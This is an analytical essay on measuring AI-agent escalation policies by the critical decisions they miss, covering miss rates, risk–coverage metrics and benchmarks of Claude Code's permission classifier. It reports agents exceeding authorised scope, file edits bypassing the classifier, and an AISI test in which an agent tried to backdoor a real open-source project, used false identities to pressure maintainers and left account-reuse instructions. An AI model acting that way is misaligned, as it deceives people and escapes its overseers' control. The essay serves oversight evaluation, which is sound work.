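# Measuring escalation policies by the critical decisions they miss

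## Escalation policies and why average accuracy misleads

An escalation policy is a rule that sends some of an AI agent's decisions to a human reviewer and lets the rest proceed. An AI agent here means a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money. Most of its actions are harmless or easy to undo. The policy is meant to catch the few that are not, such as deleting a database, paying the wrong account or posting a confidential file on a public site.

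A decision is critical if the harm from getting it wrong would exceed a severity threshold that the testers set before the test. A miss is a critical decision that should have gone to a human but did not. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that a policy routes correctly, is a natural measure but a poor one when critical decisions are rare. It can rank policies in reverse order, giving the highest score to the policy with the most misses.

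### What the policy decides

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a short rule under which an agent escalates if any of three conditions holds: the estimated probability of success is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The first condition concerns how likely a mistake is, while the other two concern how bad it would be. A policy that uses only the first will not escalate a confident agent's mistakes, even the most harmful ones.

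Systems also differ in when they apply the rule. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the system suspends the agent, passes the decision to a higher authority (a person, a more authorised agent or an external workflow) and resumes the agent only when it receives an answer. In *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with agents in businesses, the agent finishes its task first. The system then accepts the result if its score reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a person. This second arrangement is easier to test because the threshold doesn't affect what the agent did, so an evaluator can apply many thresholds to the same saved runs without running the agent again.

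Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a layered policy used in the company's coding agent. Edits inside the project folder, file reads and searches proceed without a check. A language-model classifier checks all other actions and blocks those that look dangerous, and the agent can then look for a safer alternative. The system escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

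### Why people cannot review everything

Asking a person about every action is less safe than it seems. At one minute each, 100,000 reviews would take about 1,700 hours, and reviewers would stop paying attention long before the end. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and that users approve 97% of the prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness.

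A controlled study in the same post provides stronger evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings. Still, a drop that large suggests that reviewers check requests less carefully as a session goes on.

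*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as each escalation uses up some of their attention. Safety in the model peaks when the policy escalates fewer than all decisions, though this result comes from a model and not a study of people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and reserving human review for actions that are irreversible, novel, high-impact or low in confidence. Any workable policy will therefore let some decisions go ahead unreviewed, and a test has to establish how many of them were critical.

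### Four outcomes and five rates

Each decision is either critical or not, and the policy either escalates it or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Escalated | Not escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Caught | Miss |
| Not critical | False escalation | Correctly left alone |

A false escalation is a decision sent to a human that did not need it. "Caught" means only that the decision reached a reviewer, who may still approve it wrongly. The other basic measures are ratios of these counts:

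- The miss rate is misses divided by all critical decisions. It equals one minus recall, the term in machine learning for the share of relevant cases that a system finds.
- The residual miss rate is misses divided by all decisions that were not escalated.
- The escalation rate is the share of all decisions that go to a human.
- Coverage is the share that the agent takes without review, or one minus the escalation rate.
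- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are either caught or correctly left alone.

The miss rate and the residual miss rate divide the same number of missed critical decisions by different totals. The miss rate is the chance that the policy misses a critical decision, while the residual miss rate is the chance that a decision that went ahead without review was critical. When critical decisions are rare, the two rates can differ by a factor of a thousand.

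### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100,000 decisions, of which 100 are critical. One policy never escalates. Policy A escalates 500 decisions and catches 20 of the critical ones, and Policy B escalates 2,000 and catches 95.

| | Never escalate | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 0 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Caught | 0 | 20 | 95 |
| Misses | 100 | 80 | 5 |
| False escalations | 0 | 480 | 1,905 |
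| Correctly left alone | 99,900 | 99,420 | 97,995 |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.44% | 98.09% |
| Miss rate | 100% | 80% | 5% |
| Residual miss rate | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.005% |
| Escalation rate | 0% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Coverage | 100% | 99.5% | 98% |

The policy that does nothing has the highest accuracy, followed by Policy A and then Policy B, but ranking them by misses reverses the order. Only one decision in a thousand is critical, so misses can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, while false escalations can occur on any of the other 99,900 decisions. Compared with doing nothing, Policy B gains 0.095 points of accuracy by catching 95 critical decisions and loses 1.905 points by sending 1,905 harmless ones to a reviewer.

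About one in 21 of the decisions Policy B escalates is critical, compared with one in 25 for Policy A. Policy B still scores lower on average accuracy because it escalates four times as many decisions.

The residual miss rate ranks the three policies correctly, but all its values look reassuring. It equals the share of decisions that are critical, times the miss rate, divided by coverage. For Policy A that is 0.1% × 80% ÷ 99.5%, or about 0.08%. A reader who learns that 99.92% of the unreviewed decisions were not critical would hardly guess that four out of five critical decisions went through without review. The residual miss rate is useful for estimating how much harm remains in the unreviewed stream, but as a grade for the policy it mostly reflects how rare critical decisions were.

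Real error rates produce the same effect. Anthropic reports that the classifier in Claude Code blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 real tool calls and let through 17% of the dangerous ones in a separate set of 52 real cases. Anthropic doesn't report an overall accuracy. If we count a block as an escalation and apply these rates to the invented example, the classifier would make 17 misses and about 400 false escalations. Its accuracy would be 99.58%, below the 99.90% of a policy that never intervenes, although it would have stopped 83 of the 100 critical decisions.

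### When accuracy works, and what the miss rate needs beside it

Accuracy gives a miss and a false escalation the same weight, which is correct when the two are about equally harmful. In the example, Policy B avoids 95 misses but adds 1,905 false escalations, so it beats never escalating once a miss is more than about 20 times as harmful as a false escalation. Below that ratio, never escalating is the best of the three policies, as its accuracy suggests. Policy A is never the best choice, because it beats never escalating only above a ratio of 24, and Policy B is already better than Policy A above 19. If a false escalation takes a minute of someone's time and a miss destroys a production database, the ratio is far above all of these figures.

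Accuracy also becomes more informative as critical decisions become more common. Suppose half of the 100,000 decisions were critical and each policy kept its error rates. Never escalating would score 50%, Policy A about 60% and Policy B about 97%, so accuracy would rank the three policies correctly.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses plain accuracy in a setting that suits it, because every wrong action has the same cost and mistakes are common. Language models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then either acted on the prediction or escalated. Their predictions were right 75 to 80% of the time on average. If a wrong action costs *w*, an escalation costs *e* and the model is right with probability *p*, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*w*. Escalating has a lower expected cost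 when *p* is below 1 − *e*/*w*, which is 75% if an error costs four times as much as an escalation.

Each model's score is how often it chose the cheaper option. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when it received the cost ratio and more room to reason. A single score is fair here because wrongly acting and wrongly escalating have similar costs. Acting on a prediction with a 50% chance of being right wastes the cost of one escalation on average, and so does escalating a prediction that is certain to be right. A single score would mislead if one decision in a thousand could destroy something irreplaceable, because the two errors would no longer have similar costs.

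Replacing accuracy with the miss rate is not enough. A policy that escalates all 100,000 decisions has a miss rate of zero, but it also makes 99,900 false escalations and has an accuracy of 0.1%. It saves no work, which is DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's objection to an agent that always escalates. Random selection also lowers the miss rate if it selects enough decisions. For example, a policy that escalates half of all decisions by coin toss will miss about half of the critical ones. A report should therefore give the escalation rate alongside the miss rate. Policy B's 5% miss rate is impressive because the policy escalates only 2% of decisions, and random selection at that rate would miss about 98% of the critical ones.

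*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an escalation rate does not define an operating policy until someone also states how many cases it is expected to send to humans. Two per cent of 100,000 decisions is 2,000 reviews, and two per cent of ten million is 200,000.

Changing the setting usually moves the two error rates in opposite directions. The classifier in Claude Code has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one flags. Anthropic found that the first stage alone let through 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary traffic. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but increased missed dangerous actions to 17%. Both rates are needed to identify an operating point.

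### Where the question comes from

The problem is older than AI agents. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, where worn type or noise in the device could make a character illegible. The machine could name the character or reject it. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. An alternative criterion was the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. The theory could therefore weigh some errors more heavily than others from the start, whereas accuracy gives every error the same weight.

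Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived the best rejection rule and the relation between errors and rejections. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the rule as rejecting when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. The 75% threshold above is an instance of this rule.

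Chow's rule needs a price for rejection, and often nobody can name one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They worked instead in the tradition of selective prediction, which describes a classifier by its coverage and its selective risk, the average loss among the cases it accepts. A risk–coverage curve plots one against the other. Their method takes a trained image classifier and a target error rate, and finds a confidence threshold that meets the target with high probability. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it guaranteed an error of 2% with 99.9% probability while still answering almost 60% of the cases. (An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the classifier's top five.)

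Franc and colleagues later proved that setting a penalty for rejection, capping the selective risk and fixing a minimum coverage all lead to the same form of rule: accept the cases with the lowest expected loss and reject the rest. Which cases the rule accepts therefore depends on how loss is defined. Geifman and El-Yaniv counted every error as one, which is reasonable for photographs. If the loss is one for each miss and zero otherwise, selective risk is the residual miss rate, which also tends to look small. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), concludes that a model is of no practical use if it almost always answers but is often wrong, or if it is accurate but rarely answers.

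Both traditions leave open what happens to a case after the machine declines it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) took the human's decisions into account and called the approach learning to defer. They showed that the older methods are the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same on every example. Their example is a program that detects melanoma but does badly on unpigmented tumours. It should ordinarily pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the program should decide despite its uncertainty. They concluded that designers should train and evaluate the whole pipeline, including the human.

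*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) states the rule exactly for the case where all errors count equally: the system defers when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that input. The paper's general formulation also allows penalties that vary from case to case, which could reflect the severity of a critical decision. Later work, reviewed in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), extended the method to several experts, so that the system also chooses which person to ask.

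## Defining a critical decision and a miss

Before testers can calculate a miss rate, they have to choose how severe a decision must be to qualify as critical, who judges it, whether to count single actions or whole runs, and which decisions to include in the total. Any of these choices can change the rate a good deal even if the policy stays the same.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests Claude Code's auto mode, the layered policy described above, and gives enough detail to illustrate most of these choices with numbers. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests of the kind a software team might give an agent. They cover four tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling stale computing jobs, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stored files. Each task has 32 versions, which vary in how explicit the instruction is, how many items its wording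 could cover, and whether the setting is low-impact, such as a development queue, or high-impact, such as a production queue. For example, a user might name one job exactly, or remark that the stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers "could use attention".

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools. It attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them. If a block counts as an escalation, the miss rate is 81.0% (95% interval 73.8–87.4%). Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions.

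### Where the severity line falls

AmPermBench classes an action as unsafe if it touches anything outside the user's request, regardless of how much harm it could do, so cancelling a colleague's test job counts as much as cancelling a production job. A critical decision, as defined earlier, must also be capable of harm above a set threshold. Ji and colleagues give separate counts for low-impact and high-impact settings, so readers can recalculate the results for high-impact settings alone.

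| What counts as critical | Critical decisions | Misses | Miss rate | False escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised action | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 22 |
| Unauthorised actions in high-impact settings | 75 | 56 | 74.7% | 30 |
| All actions in high-impact settings, authorised or not | 121 | 86 | 71.1% | 14 |

Auto mode made the same 253 decisions in every row. The bottom row would suit an organisation that wants a person to confirm every production change, including those the user asked for. Under that rule, 16 blocks that Ji and colleagues count as errors become correct escalations.

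Severity can also depend on how many items an action affects. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the wording was widest. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to the size of an operation rather than to whether the user has authorised each target. The evidence for this is weak because the intervals for the two rates (83.3–100% and 65.6–88.9%) overlap, although the paper states that they do not, and because the file-deletion task, which had the most misses, makes up more of the cases at the wider levels. If the suggestion is right, this classifier would have a lower miss rate under a severity threshold based on the number of items affected than under one based on authorisation.

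Whether an edit is reversible depends on what the file controls, which a list of "safe" tools cannot capture. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project folder partly because developers can review them through version control. In AmPermBench, however, that folder held files such as a list of current jobs, and the agent could remove a job by deleting its entry. Version control can restore the list, but in a real system it might not restore the work that a cancelled job had done.

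Some testers grade an agent's conduct rather than the damage it causes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, scores each incident for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. An agent that deleted a production database by mistake would presumably score low on both, although the incident would meet almost any severity threshold based on harm.

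### Who or what sets the label

Once testers have defined a critical decision, someone has to judge which decisions meet the definition. AmPermBench treats a target as authorised if it matches the ticket number, owner and environment in the request. Ji and colleagues describe this rule as mechanical, and it does make the labels reproducible. But some requests leave out information that the rule needs. In the widest version of the job-cancelling task, the user asks to cancel "the stale jobs" rather than "my" stale jobs. The benchmark still labels one job unauthorised even though its ticket number and queue match, apparently because it belongs to someone else. A person who read the request literally might consider that job authorised, in which case allowing its cancellation would not be a miss.

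Claude Opus, a language model, applied the rule to each action. A human annotator independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with the model on 44. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82. Three of the six disagreements were over edits with no clear target. In the other three, the agent had changed an authorised target by editing a file instead of using the proper command, and the labellers disagreed about whether this method made the action unsafe.

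Reversing the six disputed labels lowers the miss rate from 81.0% to 79.6%, but that check covers only the labels in the sample. If 12% of all 253 labels (about 30) were wrong, and every error had counted a safe action as a miss, the true rate would be about 76%. Auto mode would still have missed most of the unauthorised actions in this test.

Labelling errors do more damage when what is being labelled is rare. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) looked for airline service agents that changed a booking without making a required check. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found this fault in 7% of them. On the 200 runs by Claude Sonnet 4, four automated methods gave rates of 5%, 7%, 7% and 17%. The method that gave 17% found every real case, but only 41% of the runs it flagged had the fault.

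In the invented example of 100,000 decisions, suppose a labeller identifies all 100 critical decisions but also wrongly marks one in a thousand ordinary decisions as critical, adding about 100 false cases. Policy B escalates only about 2% of ordinary decisions, so it would appear to miss about 98 of these false cases. Its measured miss rate would rise from 5% to just over 50%, even though the labeller labelled 99.9% of the decisions correctly.

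### Actions, runs and incidents

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tasked AI agents with breaking into simulated computer networks. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Most of the actions came from one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, that tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to pressure them to accept the code.

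AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, because they clustered into a few connected behaviours. The same events can therefore be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs (8% of the total) or a handful of incidents. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that these are counts, not rates. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). Even these rates are a poor basis for comparing the models, because AISI has not established that it tested both under the same conditions.

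The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Treating each run as separate evidence would therefore make the margin of error too narrow. Ji and colleagues faced a similar problem, because several of their 253 actions could come from one request. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole requests rather than single actions.

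Another weakness of counting actions is that an agent can raise the total by retrying. In AmPermBench, the agent retried blocked restart commands one at a time, which increased both the number of actions and the number of false blocks. Ji and colleagues also report results by task. The agent safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks (29.7%) with no permission gate and 42 (32.8%) with auto mode. Each request was run only once, so the four-task difference could be due to chance.

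Suppose the 100 critical decisions in the invented example came from 20 runs, with five in each. If Policy B's five misses all fell in one run, 5% of runs would contain a miss. If they fell in five different runs, 25% would. Whether to count actions or runs depends on how harm arises. If one unreviewed action can destroy something, the share of runs with at least one miss is more useful. If the harm needs a long chain of actions, a reviewer who catches any early action can stop the rest, and counting each later action as a separate miss exaggerates the danger. Counts of single actions remain useful to engineers who are adjusting the gate.

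### Which decisions belong in the total

In AmPermBench, 93 of the 253 actions were exempt edits inside the project folder, so the classifier evaluated only the other 160.

| | Unauthorised actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that bypassed it | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The 70.3% figure measures the classifier's judgement. The 81.0% figure, which Ji and colleagues call "end-to-end", covers every route an action can take, so it measures what a user of the whole system would face. No human reviewer took part in the test, so that figure does not include critical actions that a person saw and wrongly approved.

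A perfect classifier that still didn't check file edits would leave 51 misses, or 36% of the unauthorised actions. If the existing classifier also checked the edits and did no better on them than on other actions, it would stop only about 15 of the 51, and the overall miss rate would still be about 70%.

Of the 51 harmful bypasses, 49 occurred in the file-deletion task. When the agent could not find the expected command-line tool, it edited the record of stored files directly. Ji and colleagues found no attempt to evade the gate; the agent used whatever tool was available. Any policy that checks only some routes can miss critical decisions in this way. If 20 of the 100 critical decisions in the invented example took a route that Policy B does not check, and Policy B missed 5% of the other 80, it would have 24 misses instead of five.

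The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks. File deletion accounted for 84 of the 142 unauthorised actions and had a miss rate of 92.9%, while job cancellation had a rate of 53.1%. Giving the four tasks equal weight would lower the overall rate to about 75%.

Differences in the mix also explain why Ji and colleagues see no contradiction between their 81% and Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's figure comes from real developer work in which agents overstepped by accident, whereas AmPermBench deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. The benchmark also covers only four artificial tasks and one kind of danger, an agent exceeding the scope of a request. We therefore can't use the 81% to estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, or the 17% to judge how well it handles ambiguous requests.

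Some published counts have no usable total. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic first found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations. Anthropic found a fourth after widening the search to a batch the first scan had missed. The count of four covers only the transcripts searched, and a wider search could raise it again.

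### Near misses

An agent can skip a required check and still reach the right result. In an example from Rabinovich and colleagues, a customer asks to cancel a flight and says they booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the database ends in the correct state and an ordinary test counts the run as a success, even though the same behaviour would have broken the airline's policy if the customer had lied. Rabinovich and colleagues call such lucky successes near misses.

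To find them, the researchers used software that turns a written policy into a short guard program for each tool that changes records. For every such change in a saved run, they executed the guard, noted what information it had to look up, and checked whether the agent had made that lookup, or an equivalent one, earlier in the run. If it hadn't, the agent had acted without the facts it needed. They tested six models, each for 200 runs, on a corrected version of the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers.

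Near misses made up 8–17% of the runs in which the agent changed a record, and 4–8.5% of all runs. The paper also describes the 8–17% as a share of successful runs, but that cannot be right, because in its results Qwen2.5-72b changed a record in 144 runs and succeeded in fewer than 80. Dividing by successful runs gives roughly 7–16% and moves Qwen2.5-72b from the lowest rate of the six models to nearly the highest. The set-up also matters, because agents most often skipped checking a flight's status, and the researchers had added the dedicated tool for that check themselves.

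A broader rule produces far higher figures. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined successful runs by three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the earlier version of the benchmark. It disqualified a success for any of six kinds of fault, including breaking a rule, misstating the policy and leaving a customer's question unanswered. Between 27% and 78% of the successes were disqualified, depending on the model and task. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. A bigger problem for a miss rate is that the rule counts faults such as an unanswered question about a retail order, which would fall below any sensible severity line.

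Counting only actual harm avoids this inflation and measures what an organisation ultimately wants to prevent, but the result depends on luck. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its 122 runs, so a count of harm alone would be zero. Yet AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One member of the public opened the agent's malicious code, but in an isolated environment built for such code. If that person had been less careful, the same agent behaviour could have caused harm.

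A critical decision is defined by its potential harm, so a miss still counts when the outcome is good. A near miss should count if the decision was above the threshold for potential harm and should have gone to a person but did not. A skipped lookup before a trivial change should not count, because the potential harm is too small. Reporting actual harm separately distinguishes whether a critical decision was missed from whether the miss caused harm. Using potential harm makes labelling harder, because someone has to judge what could have happened as well as what did.

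### Escalations that come too late

An escalation can reach a person after the harm has occurred. In the AISI evaluation, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. The institute's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The main attack lasted 34.5 hours, according to the timeline from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026). A project maintainer's refusal, not the alert, kept the malicious code out. The monitoring caught this attack if any alert to staff counts as a catch, but missed it if the alert has to come in time to prevent the attempt.

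*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how promptly a monitor flags a harmful run. Its dataset contains 9,429 records of coding agents at work, generated by language models based on 127 patterns of real incidents, and marks the step at which each harmful run first went wrong. The early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful runs in which the first alert comes at that step or within the next three. Multiplying this rate by recall gives the share of all harmful runs that the monitor flagged within that window.

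One monitor with 847 text-matching rules had a recall of 86%, or a miss rate of 14%. Its early intervention rate was only 0.23, so it gave a well-timed first alert in about 20% of harmful runs. Counting every badly timed alert as a miss raises the miss rate to about 80%.

More than three-quarters of those alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong, and Felicia and colleagues treat them as false alarms. That is fair if a reviewer approves the harmless code and stops paying attention, but too strict if the reviewer keeps watching or the monitor raises a second alert at the right moment, because the measure counts only the first alert.

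The three-step allowance doesn't suit every kind of harm. Stopping a gradual data leak after three steps may save most of the data, but stopping an agent even one step after it deletes a database is too late. For an irreversible action, an escalation should count as a catch only if the system holds the action until the reviewer answers. For slower harms, testers can set the deadline at the last step where stopping the agent would still keep the damage below the severity line. If 15 of the 95 critical decisions that Policy B escalates reached the reviewer after that deadline, its miss rate would rise from 5% to 20%.

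## What risk–coverage curves show and hide

The miss rate and the escalation rate describe a policy at one threshold, while a risk–coverage curve describes it at every threshold by plotting selective risk against coverage. Researchers mostly use the curve to compare confidence scores, which rank decisions from most to least likely to be right. It suits that purpose, but it doesn't show whether an escalation policy catches the critical decisions. Two policies can have identical curves even though one catches every critical decision and the other misses them all.

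### Building the curve

Franc and colleagues describe how to plot the curve from a test of *n* decisions. The evaluator sorts the decisions by confidence, highest first, and accepts only the first. The evaluator then lowers the threshold to accept the second, then the third, until the agent takes every decision without review. After *k* decisions, coverage is *k*/*n*, and selective risk is the total loss on the accepted decisions divided by *k*. Each value of *k* gives one point on the curve. Most studies set the loss at one for an error and zero for a correct answer, so in those studies selective risk is the error rate among accepted decisions.

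Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, ranked from most to least confident, and the decisions at ranks 2 and 9 are wrong. Only one of the ten decisions is critical. In List 1 it is the error at rank 9, and in List 2 it is the error at rank 2. The table also gives the generalized risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by all ten decisions instead of by the number accepted.

| Accepted | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Generalized risk | Misses, List 1 | Misses, List 2 |
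|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 14.3% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 22.2% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 1 |

The two lists have the same values in the risk columns. If the policy accepts the top seven decisions and escalates the other three, both lists have a selective risk of 1/7. But the policy escalates the only critical decision in List 1, for a miss rate of zero, and accepts the only one in List 2, for a miss rate of 100%. No statistic calculated from the curve can distinguish the two lists, because the curve weights all errors equally.

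The list with the better curve can even have the worse outcome. In List 3, the critical error is at rank 4 and the ordinary one at rank 9. Its selective risk is lower than List 1's when the policy accepts two or three decisions, and equal everywhere else. Yet when the policy accepts seven, it misses the critical decision in List 3 but not in List 1. *UtilityBench* (2026), which deals with language models whose errors have different costs, proves in general form that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage and still differ in cost, and that a system with the better curve can have the higher cost.

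### Reducing the curve to one number

The area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, is the average of the selective risks at all *n* coverages. Lower is better, and the AURC is 0.214 for both List 1 and List 2. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk at a coverage chosen uniformly at random. A common variant, excess AURC, subtracts the area under the best possible ordering. Here, the best ordering puts both errors at the bottom of the list and has an area of 0.031, so the excess is 0.183.

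An error at rank *t* raises the selective risk at every coverage from that rank onwards, so it adds (1/*t* + 1/(*t* + 1) + … + 1/*n*)/*n* to the AURC. In the ten-case lists, the error at rank 2 adds 0.193 and the error at rank 9 adds 0.021. In a list of 100,000 decisions, an error at rank 1 adds about 17 times as much as one halfway down.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weighting is a mistake. Selective risk is the chance that an accepted decision is wrong, which is useful to a patient whose scan a machine has just read. But averaging it over thresholds gives great weight to the first few cases, where a single error can push the rate to 50%. They propose averaging the generalized risk instead, which is the chance that a decision is both wrong and accepted. The result is the area under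 the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). An error at rank *t* of *n* adds (*n* − *t* + 1)/*n*² to this area, so an error at the top counts only about twice as much as one halfway down.

The AUGRC has a simple relation to two familiar quantities:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Here acc is the share of decisions the agent gets right. AUROC_f is the chance that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct decision, so it is 1 for a perfect ordering and ½ for a random one. The first term comes from bad ordering, and it grows with how common error–success pairs are and with the share of them that the score puts in the wrong order. The second term comes from the errors themselves, and it remains even when the ordering is perfect, because at high enough coverage the system has to accept some errors.

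Traub and colleagues explain the sum as the chance that, of two cases drawn at random, either both are errors or one is an error with higher confidence than the other, which is correct. Strictly, the sum is half that chance, so the AUGRC cannot exceed ½.

In the ten-case lists, acc is 0.8. The two errors and eight correct decisions form 16 pairs, and the score orders eight of them correctly, so AUROC_f is ½. The formula gives 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, the same as for a random ordering. (Averaging the generalized risks in the table gives 0.11, because the formula treats the curve as continuous. The gap shrinks as *n* grows.) A random ordering would have an average AURC of 0.20, so the same list's AURC of 0.214 is slightly worse than random. The difference comes from the one confident error at rank 2.

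### What changed when the metric changed

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The top three differed between the two rankings on five of the six datasets. Both rankings were stable across 500 resampled versions of each test set, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

In a detailed comparison of two methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one method had higher accuracy and ordered its errors better, but the other had the better (lower) AURC. The first method made 446 errors, and four of them, among the cases it was most confident about, were enough to raise its AURC significantly. The most confident errors of both methods included ambiguous pictures and pictures with wrong labels. AURC may therefore magnify mistakes in the test's labels, which are already a problem when critical decisions are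 rare.

The same research group had earlier recommended AURC in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022). They wanted a single score that covered both how often a classifier fails and how well its confidence identifies the failures, and they considered AURC's balance between the two meaningful. The later experiment shows that the choice of metric matters, but the right metric still depends on how bad a confident error is.

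Neither weighting suits an escalation policy. If the policy escalates the least confident 2% of decisions, an error at the top of the list and an error halfway down both go unreviewed and cause their full harm. Yet AURC weights the first error 17 times as heavily as the second, and AUGRC weights it twice as heavily. AUGRC also counts a critical error the same as a trivial one, so it cannot distinguish List 1 from List 2 either.

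### Tied scores and small samples

The procedure above assumes that every decision has a different confidence score, but language models often repeat a few values. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026), the model's self-reported confidence took only four distinct values, with more than 91% of the scores tied. The AURC depends on the order within each tied group, which is arbitrary. Suppose the top seven of the ten decisions share one score and one of them is an error, while the other error stays at rank 9. The AURC would be 0.07 if the data file listed the error last among the seven, and 0.31 if it listed it first.

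*ShiftGuard* (2026) solves this exactly by averaging over all possible orders of the tied cases. If a group of *g* tied cases contains *b* errors and follows *t* cases with *a* errors, the expected selective risk after *j* cases from the group is (*a* + *jb*/*g*)/(*t* + *j*). In the example, this gives an AURC of 0.155 however the file is sorted. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does the same for AUGRC, while the medical study shuffled the ties 200 times. Franc and colleagues broke ties by position in the data, which is reproducible but could favour one method by accident.

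Averaging makes the metric fair, but a threshold still can't separate decisions with the same score. If 30,000 of the 100,000 decisions in the invented example shared the lowest score, no threshold could escalate exactly 2,000 of them. The policy would have to escalate all 30,000 or pick among them at random, and a random 2,000 would catch about 7% of the critical decisions in the group.

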